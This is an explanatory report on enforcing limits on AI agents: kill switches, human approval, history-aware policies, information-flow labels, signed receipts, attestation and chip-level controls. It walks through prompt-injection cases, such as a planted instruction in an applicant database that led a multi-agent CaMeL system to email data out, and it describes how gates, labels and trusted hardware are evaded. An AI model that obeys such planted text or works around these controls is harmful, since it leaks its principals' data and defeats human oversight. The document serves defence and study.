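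Under Microsoft's draft specification for execution control, the kill switch should try to hand an agent's half-finished steps to a substitute agent before ending the first one. If the handover fails, the switch marks the steps for compensation, meaning an action that undoes or offsets them. Each action's description states in advance whether the action is reversible, how to reverse it and how long that remains possible, up to one day. When a process of several steps fails, the software undoes the completed steps in reverse order.

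The draft also requires the software to record "terminated = false" if the agent's termination routine is missing, crashes or does not answer in time (five seconds by default). But the software must remove the agent from the kill switch's register even after a failed attempt. As written, a second attempt would have no termination routine to call unless somebody had registered the agent again.

So two systems could report the same job as "stopped" when one has blocked all new effects and the other has let half-finished steps complete. A standard could avoid this by requiring two reports. The first would confirm that the system is blocking new effects and list every action whose outcome is unknown. The second would follow once each of those actions had finished or been undone. In the database example, A would receive the first report at once, with a warning that both databases were offline.

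Each tool's owner would also have to declare beforehand whether to finish an interrupted action, reverse it or leave it for a person. The agent is a poor choice to decide this, since someone may be stopping it because its judgement has failed. Reversal can also do harm. For example, cancelling a payment after the seller has shipped the goods leaves the seller unpaid.

### What an approval is worth

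Even a pause that holds every action only gives a person time to decide. Khan's guarantee does not cover the quality of that decision, and he mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine proposes. Article 14 expects overseers to remain aware of this tendency.

How many fraudulent orders get through approval depends heavily on the reviewer. Suppose A's agents submit 300 orders a day, three of which are fraudulent. Reading all 300 at 30 seconds each takes two and a half hours. A reviewer who catches 90% of the fraudulent orders lets one through every three or four days. If tiredness lowers that rate to 30%, about two get through every day. A cannot work out the reviewer's catch rate from the log of approvals.

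The most direct remedy is to ask the reviewer less often. Progent needed a person for only 6% of its rule changes. If A's rules could clear all but 6% of its orders, the reviewer would have 18 to read, which would take nine minutes. However, nobody would see a fraudulent order that the rules cleared. Asking less often also gives an attacker a reason to make the agent submit many harmless requests before the one that matters, so a company should limit the number of requests as well as the number of actions.

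An approval request should show the reviewer the values that the tool will use. A manager who sees only "Pay supplier 17?" can't notice a wrong amount or a changed bank account. The values should come from the tool call, not from the agent's summary, because a manipulated agent may write a misleading summary.

An approval rule also needs a deadline. Khan tested a timer that rejects a held action after a set period, and the gate then refused a late approval. Rejection is the safer default for a payment. For an action that prevents harm, such as closing a leaking account, a missed request could be the worse error, and the company would have to arrange for a second reviewer.

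A company can measure its reviewers' attention by occasionally inserting bad orders that the payment tool will never carry out and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport X-ray machines test security staff in a similar way by showing images of weapons that are not in the bag. The result gives A an actual detection rate for the calculation above, though the rate may be too high if reviewers learn to recognise the planted orders.

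## Rules that depend on earlier actions and on where data came from

A manager who approves an agent's email sees the email but not what the agent read before writing it. Most automatic checks have the same limitation. For example, A's purchasing agent is allowed to read a confidential file of rival suppliers' prices, because it has to compare bids, and to email suppliers, because it has to ask about delivery. If it emails supplier 17 after reading the file, it could disclose the rivals' prices, even though both actions are permitted. A rule to prevent this must refer to what the agent has already done or to where the text of the email came from.

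Checks that don't track earlier actions also miss repetition. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, sent 500 financial requests, each valid by itself, to two versions of a risk-scoring system. The version that scored each request separately approved all 500, while the one that also counted earlier requests approved two, then sent requests for review and soon began refusing them.

### A rule over an execution path

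Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give such rules a general form. An execution path is the sequence of steps that an agent takes on a task, where each step has a type (a model call, a tool call or a delegation), an input and an output. Before the next step, each policy *j* computes

*π*ⱼ(*a*, *P*, *s*, *Σ*), a number from 0 to 1,

where *a* is the agent, *P* is the path so far, *s* is the proposed action and *Σ* is a record that all of the organisation's agents share. The number is the probability that the action would break the rule. For the price file, the policy returns 1 if *s* is an email to an outsider and *P* includes reading the file, and 0 otherwise. A graduated version divides the highest sensitivity level the agent has read by the top of the scale, so level 3 out of 4 gives 0.75.

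In this account, ordinary access control considers only the agent and the type of action, not the path. A prompt makes some paths less likely but computes nothing. Kaptein and colleagues conclude that only a check at run time can enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps. An existing decision point could make this check if the enforcement point sent it the relevant history, as A's host did with the week's spending, but access control usually lacks a reliable record of the path.

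The framework combines the policies' answers into one score,

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂)…(1 − *π*ₙ).

This is the probability of at least one violation if the policies are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so the system might block an action even though every policy gave it a low score. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem but expect most practical policies to give yes-or-no answers, which avoid it. They also acknowledge that their own software's scores are severity ratings, not measured probabilities, and they report no experiments.

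### What the system has to remember

The enforcement point can keep a few values and update them after each action, instead of rereading the whole path at every step. These values might include the highest sensitivity level so far, whether a person has given approval, the number of steps, and running totals of money or calls. What it records determines which mistakes the system makes. For example, after reading the price file, A's agent might send supplier 17 a harmless request for a catalogue or an email that quotes the rivals' prices.

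| What the system records | Request for a catalogue | Email quoting rivals' prices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the current action | Allowed | Allowed |
| The types of action taken in this session | Blocked | Blocked |
| A label on each piece of data | Allowed | Blocked, if the labels are accurate |

A rule that depends on earlier actions must also define which of them count together. An early version of Fernandez's system pooled all of an agent's requests, so a burst of harmless operations in one area caused refusals in an unrelated one. The next version kept a separate count for each combination of agent, operation and resource. That removed the false refusals, but each agent now gets two approvals for the same operation on the same resource, so ten agents working together get 20.

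### Forbidden combinations of actions

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, enforces rules like the one about the price file with a history of action types. A policy author assigns each tool to a type, such as "read" or "send externally", and lists the pairs of types that must not occur in one session. A gateway outside the model refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. When one agent delegates to another, the permitted actions *A* and the forbidden pairs *X* combine as

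*A* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ and *X* = *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂,

so a helper may do only what both sets of rules permit, and it inherits every prohibition.

Muruaga proves that no sequence of admitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. When the agent attempts the second action of a pair, the first is already in the history, so the gateway refuses. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The list is complete. For every forbidden outcome, it contains at least one pair of actions which that outcome requires.
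- The gateway admits actions one at a time. Otherwise one helper could read the file while another sent an email, and both would pass because neither action was in the history yet.
- The list stays the same throughout the session.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, the complete list of forbidden pairs blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing. Tools must also be classified correctly. On another benchmark, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because two data-export tools had been classified as "write". Forbidding pairs alone also doesn't stop an agent that reads a file, copies it into a new document and sends the copy to a colleague, so Muruaga adds forbidden sequences of three or more steps. An attacker can still read in one session and send in the next, since each session starts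 with an empty history.

Muruaga also tested the design on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, to simulate an attacker who already controlled the model. No attempt to send data or money out succeeded with the gateway, compared with 75% to 100% without it, depending on the domain and the kind of attack. In a separate test, the gateway reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve held actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

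With hand-written rules, Progent, which checks the arguments of each call, also stopped every attack in a direct comparison and left agents about as useful. These benchmarks therefore do not show that tracking earlier actions works better than good rules for single calls. Tracking matters more in cases like the price file, where the recipient is a real supplier and each call is legitimate on its own.

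### How labels spread

Labels on data can separate the catalogue request from the leaked prices. The approach, called information-flow control, goes back to work by Denning in 1976, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026). A confidentiality label limits who may receive a piece of data. An integrity label records whether its source is trustworthy enough to influence an important action. When software computes a result from several inputs, the cautious rule keeps every restriction. Only people who may read all the inputs may read the result, and the result's sources include the sources of every input:

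*readers*(result) = *readers*(input 1) ∩ *readers*(input 2)

*sources*(result) = *sources*(input 1) ∪ *sources*(input 2)

In the purchasing example, the labels develop like this:

| Step | Data | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The file of rivals' prices | A's file server | A's purchasing staff |
| 2 | Supplier 17's product page | Supplier 17's website | Anyone |
| 3 | The model's comparison of the two | Both | A's purchasing staff |
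| 4 | A question about delivery times, which the model writes after the comparison | Both | A's purchasing staff |

The question in step 4 contains nothing from the price file, but the cautious rule forbids sending it to supplier 17 because the model wrote it with the file in its context. Integrity labels spread too, because everything the model writes after step 2 may depend on an outside website. A rule against acting on untrusted data would therefore block every order. Within a few steps, nearly everything is restricted, a problem researchers call label creep.

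In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often labels spread unnecessarily. In model calls from 2,103 families of open-source projects, 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible influence on the output. Each unnecessary label then passes to every later result. Their tool, Sightline, uses the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much it draws on each part of the text. A model can read an input without using it, so the tool is trained on annotated examples to recognise attention patterns that indicate real use. It drops the labels of the other inputs. On 120 recorded turns of an agent under attack, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a rule that blocked consequential actions based on untrusted data still stopped all 34 attack calls.

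Sightline's operators can choose how often it may wrongly drop a label, for example 1% of the time. This limit holds only on average, and only if future calls resemble those used to set the threshold. An attacker who deliberately writes unusual text breaks that condition, so although the 34 blocked calls are encouraging, Sightline does not provide the certainty of the cautious rule.

A person with authority over the data can also remove a restriction. Zhou and Zhang distinguish declassification, which permits the release of restricted data, from endorsement, which permits less trusted data to influence a protected decision. A's purchasing manager could declassify the question about delivery. The model should not have this power, because planted text could cause the model to use it. Limiting the form of an answer doesn't make the answer safe to act on. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples,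 a source may answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a draft is approved for release. The answer contains almost no information, but acting on it could release confidential data outside the company. The system must therefore check that the source has the authority to approve the release.

### CaMeL and its extension to several agents

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, was an early system to use labels in agents. It uses two models. The first receives the user's request but no outside data, and writes a short Python program that sets out which tools to call. The second processes emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but cannot call tools. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes, an interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the policy. An instruction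 planted in an email cannot add a step to the program, though it can change the text of a summary.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark while completing a comparable share of tasks. Its protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the data, and the second, which coordinated the work, put the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and sent the email. Each agent had followed its own rules, but the label marking the text as untrusted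 was lost as the text passed between them.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives every request between agents two separate fields. One holds instructions and must not contain anything derived from a tool's output. The other holds data and its labels, and is never passed to the receiving agent's planning model. The researchers tested both arrangements on a version of AgentDojo that splits each job among several agents, with 949 attacks per model.

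| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for most of the average, and the newest ones resisted nearly all of these attacks without help. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to the defence could do better. They also switched off its policies on who may receive data, so the figures measure how well CaMeL protects the plan, not confidentiality.

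The protection makes the system somewhat less useful, because the first model has to plan without seeing the data. For example, it cannot carry out a to-do list in an email it never reads. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by a further 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

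### Several gates on one action

A company may have one gate for permissions, another for budgets and a third for the quality of data. Their decisions are usually combined by applying the most restrictive one, along with all the conditions the gates impose, as in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). If the gates can only allow or block an action, their order makes no difference. In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) examines what happens when a gate can also change the action.

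In one of Besanson's simulated orders, the data gate replaced an incorrect price, which raised the order's value from 31.06 to 40.02, above the agent's limit of 35.54. The permissions gate had already approved the original value, so the combined system let through an order that broke the limit. Besanson deliberately set the limit between the two values, so the example shows that the fault can occur but not how common it is. His solution is to correct the order first and then run every gate again on the corrected version. This left no violations in any of 30 simulated runs. The solution assumes that nothing changes between the last check and the action.

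The order of the gates matters if two of them can make changes. For example, A's agent tries to buy ten boxes of paper on a budget of 100 dollars. The recorded price is 8 dollars a box, but the correct price is 12. If the data gate runs first, it corrects the price, which raises the total to 120 dollars, and the budget gate then cuts the purchase to eight boxes, for 96 dollars. If the budget gate runs first, it allows all ten boxes because the total is still 80 dollars. The data gate then corrects the price, which puts the total at 120 dollars, over the budget. Besanson tried 243 combinations of quantities, prices and budgets, and switching the order of the gates changed the result in 86 of them.

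A gate's memory can also cause errors. Besanson's data gate kept values it had accepted and used them to correct later ones. If it accepted a wrong but plausible price, it could then use that price to "correct" good ones. This happened 14.7 times per run on average in his simulation of daily orders. When the gate relied on a value only after three consistent readings, the average fell to 0.2.

Applying the strictest gate's verdict does not help when every gate allows the action it checks. If A's file server approves reading the price file and its mail server approves the email, the combined verdict is still "allow". Besanson proves that a combination of gates detects only the problems that at least one of them can detect. One gate therefore has to receive information about both actions, which may come from different agents. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes cases in which one agent reads sensitive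 data, such as a phone number in a contact list, and a later agent writes it into another application, such as calendar notes.

Kaptein and colleagues use their shared record *Σ* for this. In their example, a bank must keep its traders from learning what its advisers know about pending deals. The record lists which agents have read deal data, so the gate can block an exchange that neither agent's own history would rule out. The record must be up to date when the gate reads it. In their software, updates can arrive late, so the gate may miss violations when many agents act at once.

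### Sharing labels and histories between companies

When work passes between companies, nobody has the whole record. To apply the rule about the price file to work that A delegates, A's gate would need a record of what B's agent had read and sent. That record might reveal B's other customers, their prices and B's internal tools. Even within one company, Kaptein and colleagues warn, the log contains the sensitive data that it is supposed to protect. They leave sharing such records between organisations to future research. B might also classify as "write" an action that A would call "send externally", the same kind of error that let 60 attacks through in Muruaga's test. Full histories are therefore useful inside a company but a poor candidate for a shared standard.

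B could send a summary instead. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that an agent should receive at least the highest sensitivity level that its helper encountered. But the companies would need a common scale, because B's level 3 might be A's level 1. The summary can also leak information. If B's agent reports the top level after a question about supplier 17, A learns that B holds secret information about that supplier.

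A much smaller vocabulary avoids some of these problems. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) marks each session with up to three properties: it has received untrusted input, it has had access to sensitive data, and it can communicate externally or change something. One rule forbids any session from having all three. The marks last until the system discards the session's memory, and helpers inherit them. Two companies could agree on three yes-or-no marks more easily than on a full scale of secrecy levels, and the marks disclose little.

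Session marks are also crude. A purchasing agent reads supplier websites and confidential bids as part of its job, so it would soon need approval for every order. Because the marks belong to a session, they cannot follow data that the agent passes to an unrelated party. Tracking that data requires a label on the message itself.

The most promising label to share is one that marks text as data, not an instruction, because it requires the least judgement. In multi-CaMeL, software applies this label to anything derived from a tool's output, without deciding whether the text is secret or its author is honest. A and B could apply that rule in the same way even if they disagreed about everything else. An agent with a single model that reads all its input could not keep labelled text out of its planning, but it could still require approval for payments after reading such text.

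A label meaning "do not pass this on" is harder to use. B would have to keep A's text from third parties, but would not need to know why it was confidential. But under the cautious rule, one labelled message could stop B's agent from replying to its other customers, unless B ran each customer's work in a separate session. Both labels also depend on B's software preserving them, and A could not tell from B's reply if the software had dropped one.

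## Showing another party that a constraint is enforced

Suppose A authorises B's agent to make payments of up to 500 dollars, provided that a person at B approves any payment above 300. B's agent presents this authorisation to C and asks it to pay a seller 420 dollars. C can check the 500 dollar limit because the amount is in the request, but the approval should have happened on B's machines, which neither A nor C can inspect.

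B can offer three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Example | What C can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A statement | B's contract promises approval above 300 dollars | B has made a promise, and A may have a claim if B breaks it |
| A signed record | B's gate signs a receipt for this payment, marked as approved | Somebody with the gate's key recorded an approval |
| Proof of the running code | Hardware in B's machine signs a fingerprint of the gate's software | That software was running, if the hardware is sound |

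### Signed receipts

A receipt is a signed record of one decision by an enforcement point. Farley's *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026) specifies a format for receipts. Michalak's *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (2026) also specifies the gate that produces them. Both are single-author drafts, and Michalak's was due to expire in October 2026.

In Michalak's design, the gate runs in a separate process from the agent and holds its own signing key. B's payment would go through these steps:

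1. The gate intercepts the request and checks it against the agent's authority.
2. It writes a receipt containing the time, the agent, the tool, the outcome, a hash of the request's arguments and a hash of the policy. A hash is a short value computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes it.
3. It signs the receipt and stores it.
4. If B uses a public log, the gate submits the receipt and adds the log's signature to it.
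5. It forwards the payment to C, or returns an error if the policy forbids the payment.

Because the gate stores the receipt before it forwards the payment, a crash cannot leave a payment without a record.

The hash of the arguments ties the receipt to 420 dollars and seller 17. C has the payment request, so it can compute the hash itself and compare the two, as long as both companies write the request in exactly the same form. Farley keeps arguments out of receipts for privacy and makes their hash optional. Without that hash, a receipt shows only that the gate allowed some payment.

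A plain hash also hides little, because an outsider who can guess the rest of the request can find an amount of up to 500 dollars by trying at most 50,000 values, one for each cent. Farley's optional "commitment mode" adds a random value to each field before hashing it, and lets B reveal one field while keeping the others secret.

The policy hash lets A find out which rule the gate applied, but only if B publishes the policy. Farley defines how to compute the hash and where to publish the files. A could then read the policy and see, for example, that B had set the approval threshold at $3,000.

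### Chains of receipts and public logs

B stores the receipts, so it could delete an embarrassing one. To make this detectable, each receipt can include a hash of the one before it:

*link*ᵢ = SHA-256(*receipt*ᵢ₋₁),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Suppose the gate issued 40 receipts on Friday. If B deletes number 20, the link in number 21 no longer matches anything. But if B deletes numbers 39 and 40, the other 38 still form a valid chain. Farley considers this the omission most worth guarding against, since the receipt that an operator wants to hide is usually the latest. His remedy is a signed statement of the number of receipts and the last hash, kept somewhere B cannot rewrite it.

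A transparency log can serve this purpose. It is an append-only record, usually run by another organisation, in which anyone can detect a changed or deleted entry. Browser makers already use such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. The log's signature also shows that a receipt existed by a certain time, so B cannot backdate it. Farley reports a working trial with Rekor, a public log for software signatures.

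A log cannot reveal a receipt that B never submitted. B could also keep two chains, each internally consistent, and show one to A and the other to C. A and C would notice only if they compared what they had received.

### What receipts leave out

A receipt marked "allow" records permission. It does not show that the payment went through, which takes a second receipt issued afterwards.

C may also have only B's word that the payment was approved. Farley's format has a field for the evidence behind a decision, but the gate's operator controls everything in it. C should count the approval as independent only if the approver signed it with a key that B does not control and that C obtained elsewhere. Even then, the approver's signature covers only the type of evidence, its state, a reference and perhaps a date. It does not cover anything from the receipt, so B could attach one genuine approval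 to five payments unless C checks that the reference identifies the payment in question.

Actions that bypass the gate are the largest gap. If B's gate covers only MCP calls and the agent pays through a browser, the payment produces no receipt, and the chain of receipts has no missing link to reveal it. Michalak lists this among the threats to his design. He recommends placing the gate where traffic leaves the network if agents have several ways to act, and his receipts can record where the gate was placed.

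C can close part of the gap by refusing any payment that arrives without a valid receipt, so a payment that bypassed B's gate would fail at C. This does not affect purchases that never reach C, such as those on the trade account that B's agent opened with seller 17.

Requiring receipts also makes the gate a single point of failure. If the gate cannot reach the registry of keys and revocations, Michalak lets it continue with stored data as long as it marks the receipts "degraded". C could accept degraded receipts for small payments and refuse them for large ones.

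All of this assumes that the gate runs the intended program, but B operates the gate and could change the program to record an approval for every payment. Each receipt would still have a valid signature.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation gives C evidence about the gate's software. RFC 9334, an architecture that the IETF published in 2023, divides the work among three roles. The attester is the machine in question, here the one running B's gate. The verifier assesses the evidence from that machine. The relying party, here C, decides what to do with the verifier's result. A typical exchange has five steps:

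1. C sends a fresh random value, as it does when it checks a key-bound token.
2. B's machine has hashed each layer of software before running it, and its hardware has stored the hashes.
3. The hardware signs the hashes and the random value with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. The verifier checks the certificate and compares the hashes with those of approved software.
5. The verifier sends C a signed result.

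A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to stop an administrator from altering the program after startup, which hashes taken at startup can't do. The processor encrypts the program's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The gate can create its signing key inside the TEE and have the hardware include the public key in the evidence. C can then conclude that receipts signed with that key came from the approved program, and not from a replacement B installed to approve everything.

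Somebody still has to read the gate's source code and confirm that it produces the approved hash, and they have to do this again every time B updates the gate. A hash of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, identifies the model but doesn't show what it will do.

An agent can also gain new powers while its code stays the same. In an example from Zhou's *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an agent with a certificate for writing and testing code acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its credentials remain valid. Zhou's scheme adds a hash of the complete tool list to the agent's certificate and refuses access whenever the current list doesn't match the hash. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so the owner could change what a tool does without changing the hash.

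Zhou also describes a way to check the model without special hardware. A verifier runs the model again on recorded inputs and compares the outputs. If an agent passes *n* randomly chosen checks, the share *ε* of its runs that departed from the declared model is bounded by

*ε* ≤ 1 − *α*^(1/*n*),

where *α* is the accepted risk of being wrong. With *α* at 5%, a hundred checks bring the bound to about 3% and a thousand to 0.3%. That is useful against a provider who quietly substitutes a cheaper model, but a single bad payment could easily fall within the remaining 0.3%. The method also needs models that give nearly the same output each time. Across nine models from seven providers, Zhou found a 5.8-fold difference in how consistently they did so. He proves as well that one unverifiable agent in the middle of a chain breaks the verification of everything after it, so a single supplier without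 attestation or replay could undo the others' efforts.

### How researchers have broken trusted hardware

Attestation is reliable only if the hardware's keys stay secret. In 2018, researchers exploited a flaw called Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from Intel processors using only software. Intel could respond with updates and new keys.

A physical attack is harder to repair. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) placed a device costing less than 1,000 dollars between a server's processor and its memory. The memory encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value, and these repetitions let them recover attestation keys. With a stolen key, they could forge evidence that a program was running inside a TEE when it was not. Intel and AMD exclude this kind of physical attack from the threats they say their TEEs resist.

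That exclusion matters a great deal because B may own the machine that C wants to check. Attestation is stronger evidence if the gate runs in a large cloud provider's data centre, where B's staff cannot open the servers, but C then has to trust the provider.

AI accelerators, the chips that run large models, inherit some of these weaknesses. Intel, whose attestation service supports NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips, describes an accelerator's TEE as an extension of the main processor's. Chuang and colleagues showed that forged evidence from the main processor could also defeat NVIDIA's protection.

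### Licences, meters and off switches in chips

In the cases so far, B has agreed to run a gate. A government that wants to limit how a foreign company uses AI chips can't count on such cooperation, so researchers have proposed building enforcement into the chips, using the same primitives.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report for the US think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes operating licences for chips. A security module on the chip would check for a current licence signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. Without one, the chip would stop or slow down. The licence is a signed authorisation with an expiry date, and the issuer revokes it by declining to renew it.

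A licence could also cover an amount of computation instead of a period of time. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would use up a licence for 10²¹ operations in about eleven and a half days at full speed, or longer if it was sometimes idle. As with budgets for agents, separate limits can add up to more than anyone intended, because each chip's meter counts only that chip's operations. Ten thousand chips with such licences could together perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training computation above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

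Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) proposed a more general design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A second processor would monitor the accelerator and apply rules that the governing parties could update, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both. The drawback of this flexibility is that anyone who controls the updates would also control the chip.

### What exists by late 2026

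The systems in use mostly report where chips are. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is a program that owners install on machines containing NVIDIA chips. According to NVIDIA, it gives them an inventory of their chips, health checks and attestation, though daily.dev notes that the attestation works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The location feature was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave no start date and did not explain what happens to customers who decline.

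One way to locate a chip is to time its reply to a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics permits. But if somebody extracts the chip's key, another machine near the server can answer in its place. Voltgrid News reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. The method also doesn't identify the chip's user, who may be a rental customer in another country.

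In the United States, the Chip Security Act would make checks of this general kind compulsory for exported AI chips. A June draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) gave the Commerce Department a year to require that each chip have a mechanism for reliably verifying whether someone had illegally diverted it. The act defines "mechanism" broadly. An earlier draft in the U.S. House of Representatives listed on-site audits and company certifications alongside location signals, so an exporter might comply without adding any new function to the chip.

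The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the Chip Security Act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated the government's own spending under the act at 12 million dollars through 2031. The act concerns verification, and its published requirements do not include metering computation or switching chips off.

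When NVIDIA introduced its location software, Tom's Hardware found it unclear whether the company could also disable a chip remotely. Wccftech reported NVIDIA's assurance that there was no "kill switch".

### Objections to enforcement in chips

Industry first complained that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled that the private reaction from NVIDIA, a member of the association, was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not comment, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes Foster's account more plausible, at least for location.

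Tampering is a stronger objection to licences than to location checks, because the owner of a disabled chip can gain its full use by defeating the licence and may have years to try. Advocates can answer that training a large model takes thousands of chips, so a protection that costs a few thousand dollars per chip to defeat could still deter smugglers. That answer holds only for attacks that require opening each chip, since a flaw in the licensing software could unlock all of them at once.

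A central licence issuer would also be an attractive target. A thief with its key could license smuggled chips, and an attacker who could stop renewals might shut down hospitals and banks along with the intended targets. Requiring several organisations to sign each licence makes theft harder, and licences that last several months leave time to repair an outage. But a longer licence lets a smuggled chip run longer, the same trade-off as with an agent's token.

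Foreign buyers have reason to worry about surveillance, because the software on their machines sends data to a service that an American company runs. According to Tom's Hardware, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned NVIDIA over the verification functions. NVIDIA replies that customers install the program themselves and that its code is open for inspection. This addresses the suspicion of a hidden function better than the objection to any reporting, especially now that some customers have no choice.

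Such worries could drive buyers to other suppliers. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), predicts that trade would instead grow, because a government that can detect smuggling can relax its export rules and allow larger shipments to more countries. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a later government relaxing the rules.

### Models outside any enforcement point

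Even a perfect chip licence could not enforce A's list of sellers, because the multiplications a chip performs for an approved payment look much like those for a forbidden one. Chip controls can limit who computes and how much, and attestation can support a gate that checks payments, but neither can replace that gate.

None of these mechanisms covers a person who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) and runs it on their own unmodified hardware. That person writes the host program, so they can leave out every check. No provider can revoke their access, because they have a copy of the weights. A law on new exports does not add a licence check to chips that people already own, and smaller models run on ordinary computers anyway.

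The remaining enforcement points belong to the services that such an agent tries to use. C can refuse any payment that lacks a valid authorisation, whatever model produced the request, and a mail provider can limit how many messages an account sends. If the agent breaks into a badly protected server, it faces only the checks that the server's owner has installed. If the agent writes malware and saves it to its own owner's disk, it doesn't need anyone else's permission.

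## What a common standard would have to specify

C can refuse any payment that lacks a valid authorisation, but this protects A only if both companies interpret the authorisation the same way. They can differ on four layers: the format of a message, the meaning of each field and verdict, the behaviour when something fails, and the conformance tests that show whether an implementation follows the specification.

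Suppose A's agent pays through two services, C and D, which use the same message format. The two services could still differ on the other three layers.

| Layer | "Deny" | "Revoked" |
|---|---|---|
| Message format | Both accept a message with this verdict | Both accept a signed notice with the token's number |
| Meaning | C blocks this payment. D blocks all payments to this seller for the rest of the session | C cancels the token. D also cancels every token derived from it |
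| Failure | If no verdict arrives, C blocks the payment. D pays and writes a log entry | If no notice arrives, C accepts the token until it expires. D stops after a minute without a fresh status |
| Conformance test | C's test checks that the software can read the message. D's checks that no money moved | C's test ends when the service acknowledges the notice. D's tries the token at every gateway |

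If the agent enters a wrong amount and gets "deny" from C, it can correct the amount and try again. At D, the same mistake stops all orders to that seller for the session.

A mismatch in format is usually easy to notice because the receiving program reports an error. When A2A reached version 1.0, for example, the task state "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING", and Ghumare warns that such changes affected every program that reads A2A messages. A difference in meaning, however, may cause no error. Wu and colleagues point out that two well-designed systems can disagree about which action a decision authorised, what evidence it needed, which version of the policy applied and when the decision went out of date.

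### What "approved" covers in five designs

Majid (2026), in *HGC*, used vendors' documentation to compare what a favourable decision covers in five designs.

| Design | What the decision covers | How the design enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness | One tool call | The harness waits for an explicit one-time grant |
| OpenAI Codex | One command, or a category of commands for a session | An approval policy works alongside a sandbox |
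| Claude Code | Every tool call that matches a configured rule | The software checks permissions before the call, with an optional sandbox for shell commands |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | One tool call, which a policy allows without asking a person | A gateway blocks forbidden calls, but only in its enforcing mode |
| Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (proposal) | One exact action, until the approval expires | The software checks again at execution and can limit the approval to one use |

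Majid considers these differences legitimate, but a single "approved" field cannot represent them. If A moves from a product where each approval covers one call to one where an approval covers a category of commands, and copies its old records across, a manager's consent to one order could become permission for many. The comparison is based on vendors' documentation, which may differ from what their software does.

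### Changing the agent provider with an order outstanding

Majid's proposed remedy is the Host Governance Contract (HGC). It divides the work between the agent software, which proposes actions, and a control system that decides on them and keeps the records. Majid calls the control system the "host", although it need not be the program that runs the model. A company can then replace the agent software and keep the control system.

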